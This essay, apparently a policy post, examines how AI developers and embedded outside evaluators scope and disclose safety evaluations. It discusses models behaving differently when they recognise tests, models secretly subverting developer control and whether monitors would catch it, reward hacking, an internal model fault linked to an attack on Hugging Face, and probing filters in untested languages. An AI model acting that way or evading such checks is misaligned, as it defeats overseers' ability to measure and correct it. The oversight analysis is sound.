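Anthropic's August Risk Report lists four limitations of its argument about misalignment. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. They might recognise tests more often than the company thinks. Some misalignment that appears only in particular conditions might be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. The report also has a section on considerations outside the argument's scope. These admissions are useful, but the four limitations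 describe how the argument could fail, and readers also need to know which harms the company considered and set aside.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *BenchRisk* assesses benchmarks individually. It lists 57 ways a benchmark can fail and 196 measures that can reduce the risk, then gives each benchmark reliability scores between 0 and 1. The average scores of the 26 benchmarks assessed so far range from about 0.12 to 0.71, and only two are above 0.5. A benchmark's makers could use the list to check their own work and state which failures they haven't addressed. But a suite of 20 highly reliable benchmarks could still leave out cyberattacks, so *BenchRisk* can't replace a scope statement for the whole suite.

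Barnett and Thiergart (2024) go further in *Declare and Justify*, proposing that regulators require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. These include the assumptions that the threat modelling is comprehensive, that the test tasks are valid stand-ins for the real danger, and that testers drew out the model's full capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart think many such assumptions can't currently be justified well. An honest scope statement would therefore admit that some assumptions are poorly justified, and a rule that punished developers for every such admission would encourage vague wording.

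Readers also need to know exactly what testers measured. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests asking what each evaluation measured and what claims that measurement supports. For example, a model's ability to find errors that someone has added to a published laboratory protocol isn't direct evidence that it can help a person whose experiment has failed.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains how Claude Mythos 5.2 received a figure of 43% for evaluation awareness. An investigator examines the model's internal activity, and a judge rates each transcript. A transcript counts if the model seems to have treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, whether or not it said so. Readers could easily mistake the figure for the share of transcripts in which the model voiced suspicion, which would be less worrying.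 According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it changed for better or worse. A scope statement would list that as an untested condition.

Evaluators' disclosure habits differ partly because their positions and interests differ. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), notes these differences among developers, outside evaluators, government agencies and independent researchers, and tries to set out principles that would suit them all.

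### The terms given to outside evaluators

A developer that writes its own scope statement may leave out the same things it left out of its tests. Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access close to an employee's, might notice these omissions, but only if the developer lets them look and publish what they find.

Until recently the terms were quite restrictive. In 2025, OpenAI reviewed and approved outside assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Excerpts from its contracts treat both the contract terms and the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that each of the four companies METR assessed in spring 2026 approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. Anthropic had engaged Jurkovic and colleagues before it changed its terms, so it could have vetoed their October review.

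Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes new terms that give six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the organisations can publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The assessors and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, give further details. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the fullest account of any one agreement.

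| Assessor | What it examines | Main conditions on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, with employee-like access | Narrow redactions; no veto |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Redactions and possible delays |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
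| Transluce, at OpenAI | The scope and quality of tests OpenAI runs after training | Redactions; nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to monitor and correct training | Publishes some findings; works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Two of OpenAI's assessors have been asked to look for omissions. METR's task includes looking for failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed, and it can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. Transluce will review whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking.

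All four assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. They don't cover harms such as users' emotional reliance on a chatbot, so even excellent reports would contain little information about those harms.

Transluce's staff will have access to at least one internal-only model but can publish results only for released ones. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests miss a fault in an internal-only model, like the one that drove the attack on Hugging Face, the finding would go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which receives the unredacted report, but not to the public.

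Redactions do less damage when readers know about them. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research has similar rights, which it calls "meta-transparency", and its reports will list questions it couldn't assess. That makes these agreements much better than the 2025 contracts, even if OpenAI ends up withholding the same facts. A redaction can still remove what readers most need. For example, METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up was heavily redacted, and it came out three weeks after Anthropic announced its new terms.

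Money is less of a problem than one might expect. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot either, but Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks more like contracting for OpenAI.

Critics think OpenAI promised evaluators more access than this, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in September that they would get "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance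 approaches Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

NPR also reports OpenAI's reply that there are no standards for this kind of work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. This is fair for a first attempt, and Transluce has already agreed with OpenAI to aim for a broader assessment in early 2027. But I think Von Arx is right about the value of conversations with employees, who "help you find your blind spots". An assessor reading staff discussions might have found the early warning that one OpenAI team had before the attack on Hugging Face, while one who could see only an agreed set of test results probably wouldn't have.

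### Checking claims or producing evidence

Evaluators disagree about what they should do with access once they have it. Apollo Research proposes that outsiders carry out "training-run assessments", which examine intermediate versions of a model, the tasks and rewards used in training, and how the developer responded to warning signs, or else verify the developer's own safety claims. Its work at OpenAI is organised around four claims:

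1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert control.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The safeguards would detect the reasoning behind it.

This is useful because everyone knows in advance what would count against OpenAI. One confirmed case of a model attempting subversion during internal use would refute the third claim. A thorough search that found nothing could not prove the claim but would make it more plausible.

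Assessors who check a list of claims are likely to miss whatever the list leaves out. For example, a model that carelessly deleted a customer's records would still be consistent with all four claims.

Cotra thinks the field isn't ready to focus on verification. She argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to prove or disprove, and that no company has published a set of claims covering all the important questions. She proposes that outside investigators form their own hypotheses, look for many ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as they can.

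Cotra gives three reasons for publishing the evidence as well as the verdict. Companies could learn from one another's practices, which they find hard to discuss privately for legal and competitive reasons. Scientists outside the companies, who would gain much less from moving fast, could help set standards. Readers could also tell a good evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company paying for the computers. Cotra works for METR, which does this kind of investigation, but she writes in a personal capacity.

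Cotra has the stronger case on finding omissions, because an investigator who isn't confined to a developer's claims can ask about things the developer never considered. But her approach makes it harder to compare companies. If METR investigated two companies and found more problems at one of them, the difference might come from which questions its staff happened to pursue. A finding of no problems is also hard to interpret unless the investigators say where they looked, so they need a scope statement as much as developers do.

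Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims and to judge its practices against outside standards. Their four kinds of risk include social effects such as addiction to AI, which a list of claims about subversion would not cover. They also want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. For example, a finding about a model without internet access would lapse if the model were given access.

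One auditing framework defines four levels of assurance, based on how far auditors have to take the company's word. At the top level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, so for now even an embedded evaluator has to trust the company to some extent.

### The costs of disclosure

A published list of omissions could help attackers. If a developer announced that it hadn't tested its filters in Swahili, people would soon use Swahili to try to get past them. Anthropic gives this risk and commercial sensitivity as reasons for not publishing everything. Software companies face the same problem with security flaws and usually fix a flaw before announcing it. AI developers could do the same for particular weaknesses but immediately disclose broad gaps, such as having no tests for chemical weapons.

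Outside readers can't tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company. Evaluators could label each redaction with its reason. Brundage and colleagues propose giving boards and some regulators the full text, which would let them check those reasons.

Publishing evidence also conflicts with keeping scenarios hidden, because models may learn from anything on the internet. Evaluators can partly avoid this conflict by publishing their methods and results immediately but the scenarios only after retiring them. Cotra says METR's report on the Hugging Face attack included an appendix on methodology but left out the investigators' prompts and code.

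A long list of omissions can hide the serious ones. Suppose a scope statement names 200 omissions, three of them serious. A reader who looks closely at ten chosen at random has only about a 14% chance of seeing any of the three. Putting the worst omissions first would help, although someone has to judge which they are. Length also doesn't guarantee candour. *Anthropic Risk Report* welcomes the amount Anthropic disclosed in its 186 pages, but only on the presumption that the company isn't "silently omitting the worst of it".

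Outside evaluators may also share the developers' blind spots. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies use SecureBio's biological tests, so a mistake by METR or SecureBio could affect two of the largest developers at once. Staff from Apollo, METR and Transluce all contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Such people may be financially independent of the companies but still have read the same papers and worry about the same things. Bringing in people from other fields would probably reduce this problem more than adding another team of AI researchers. A fraud investigator or a school counsellor might know little about reinforcement learning but have a much better idea of how people get hurt.
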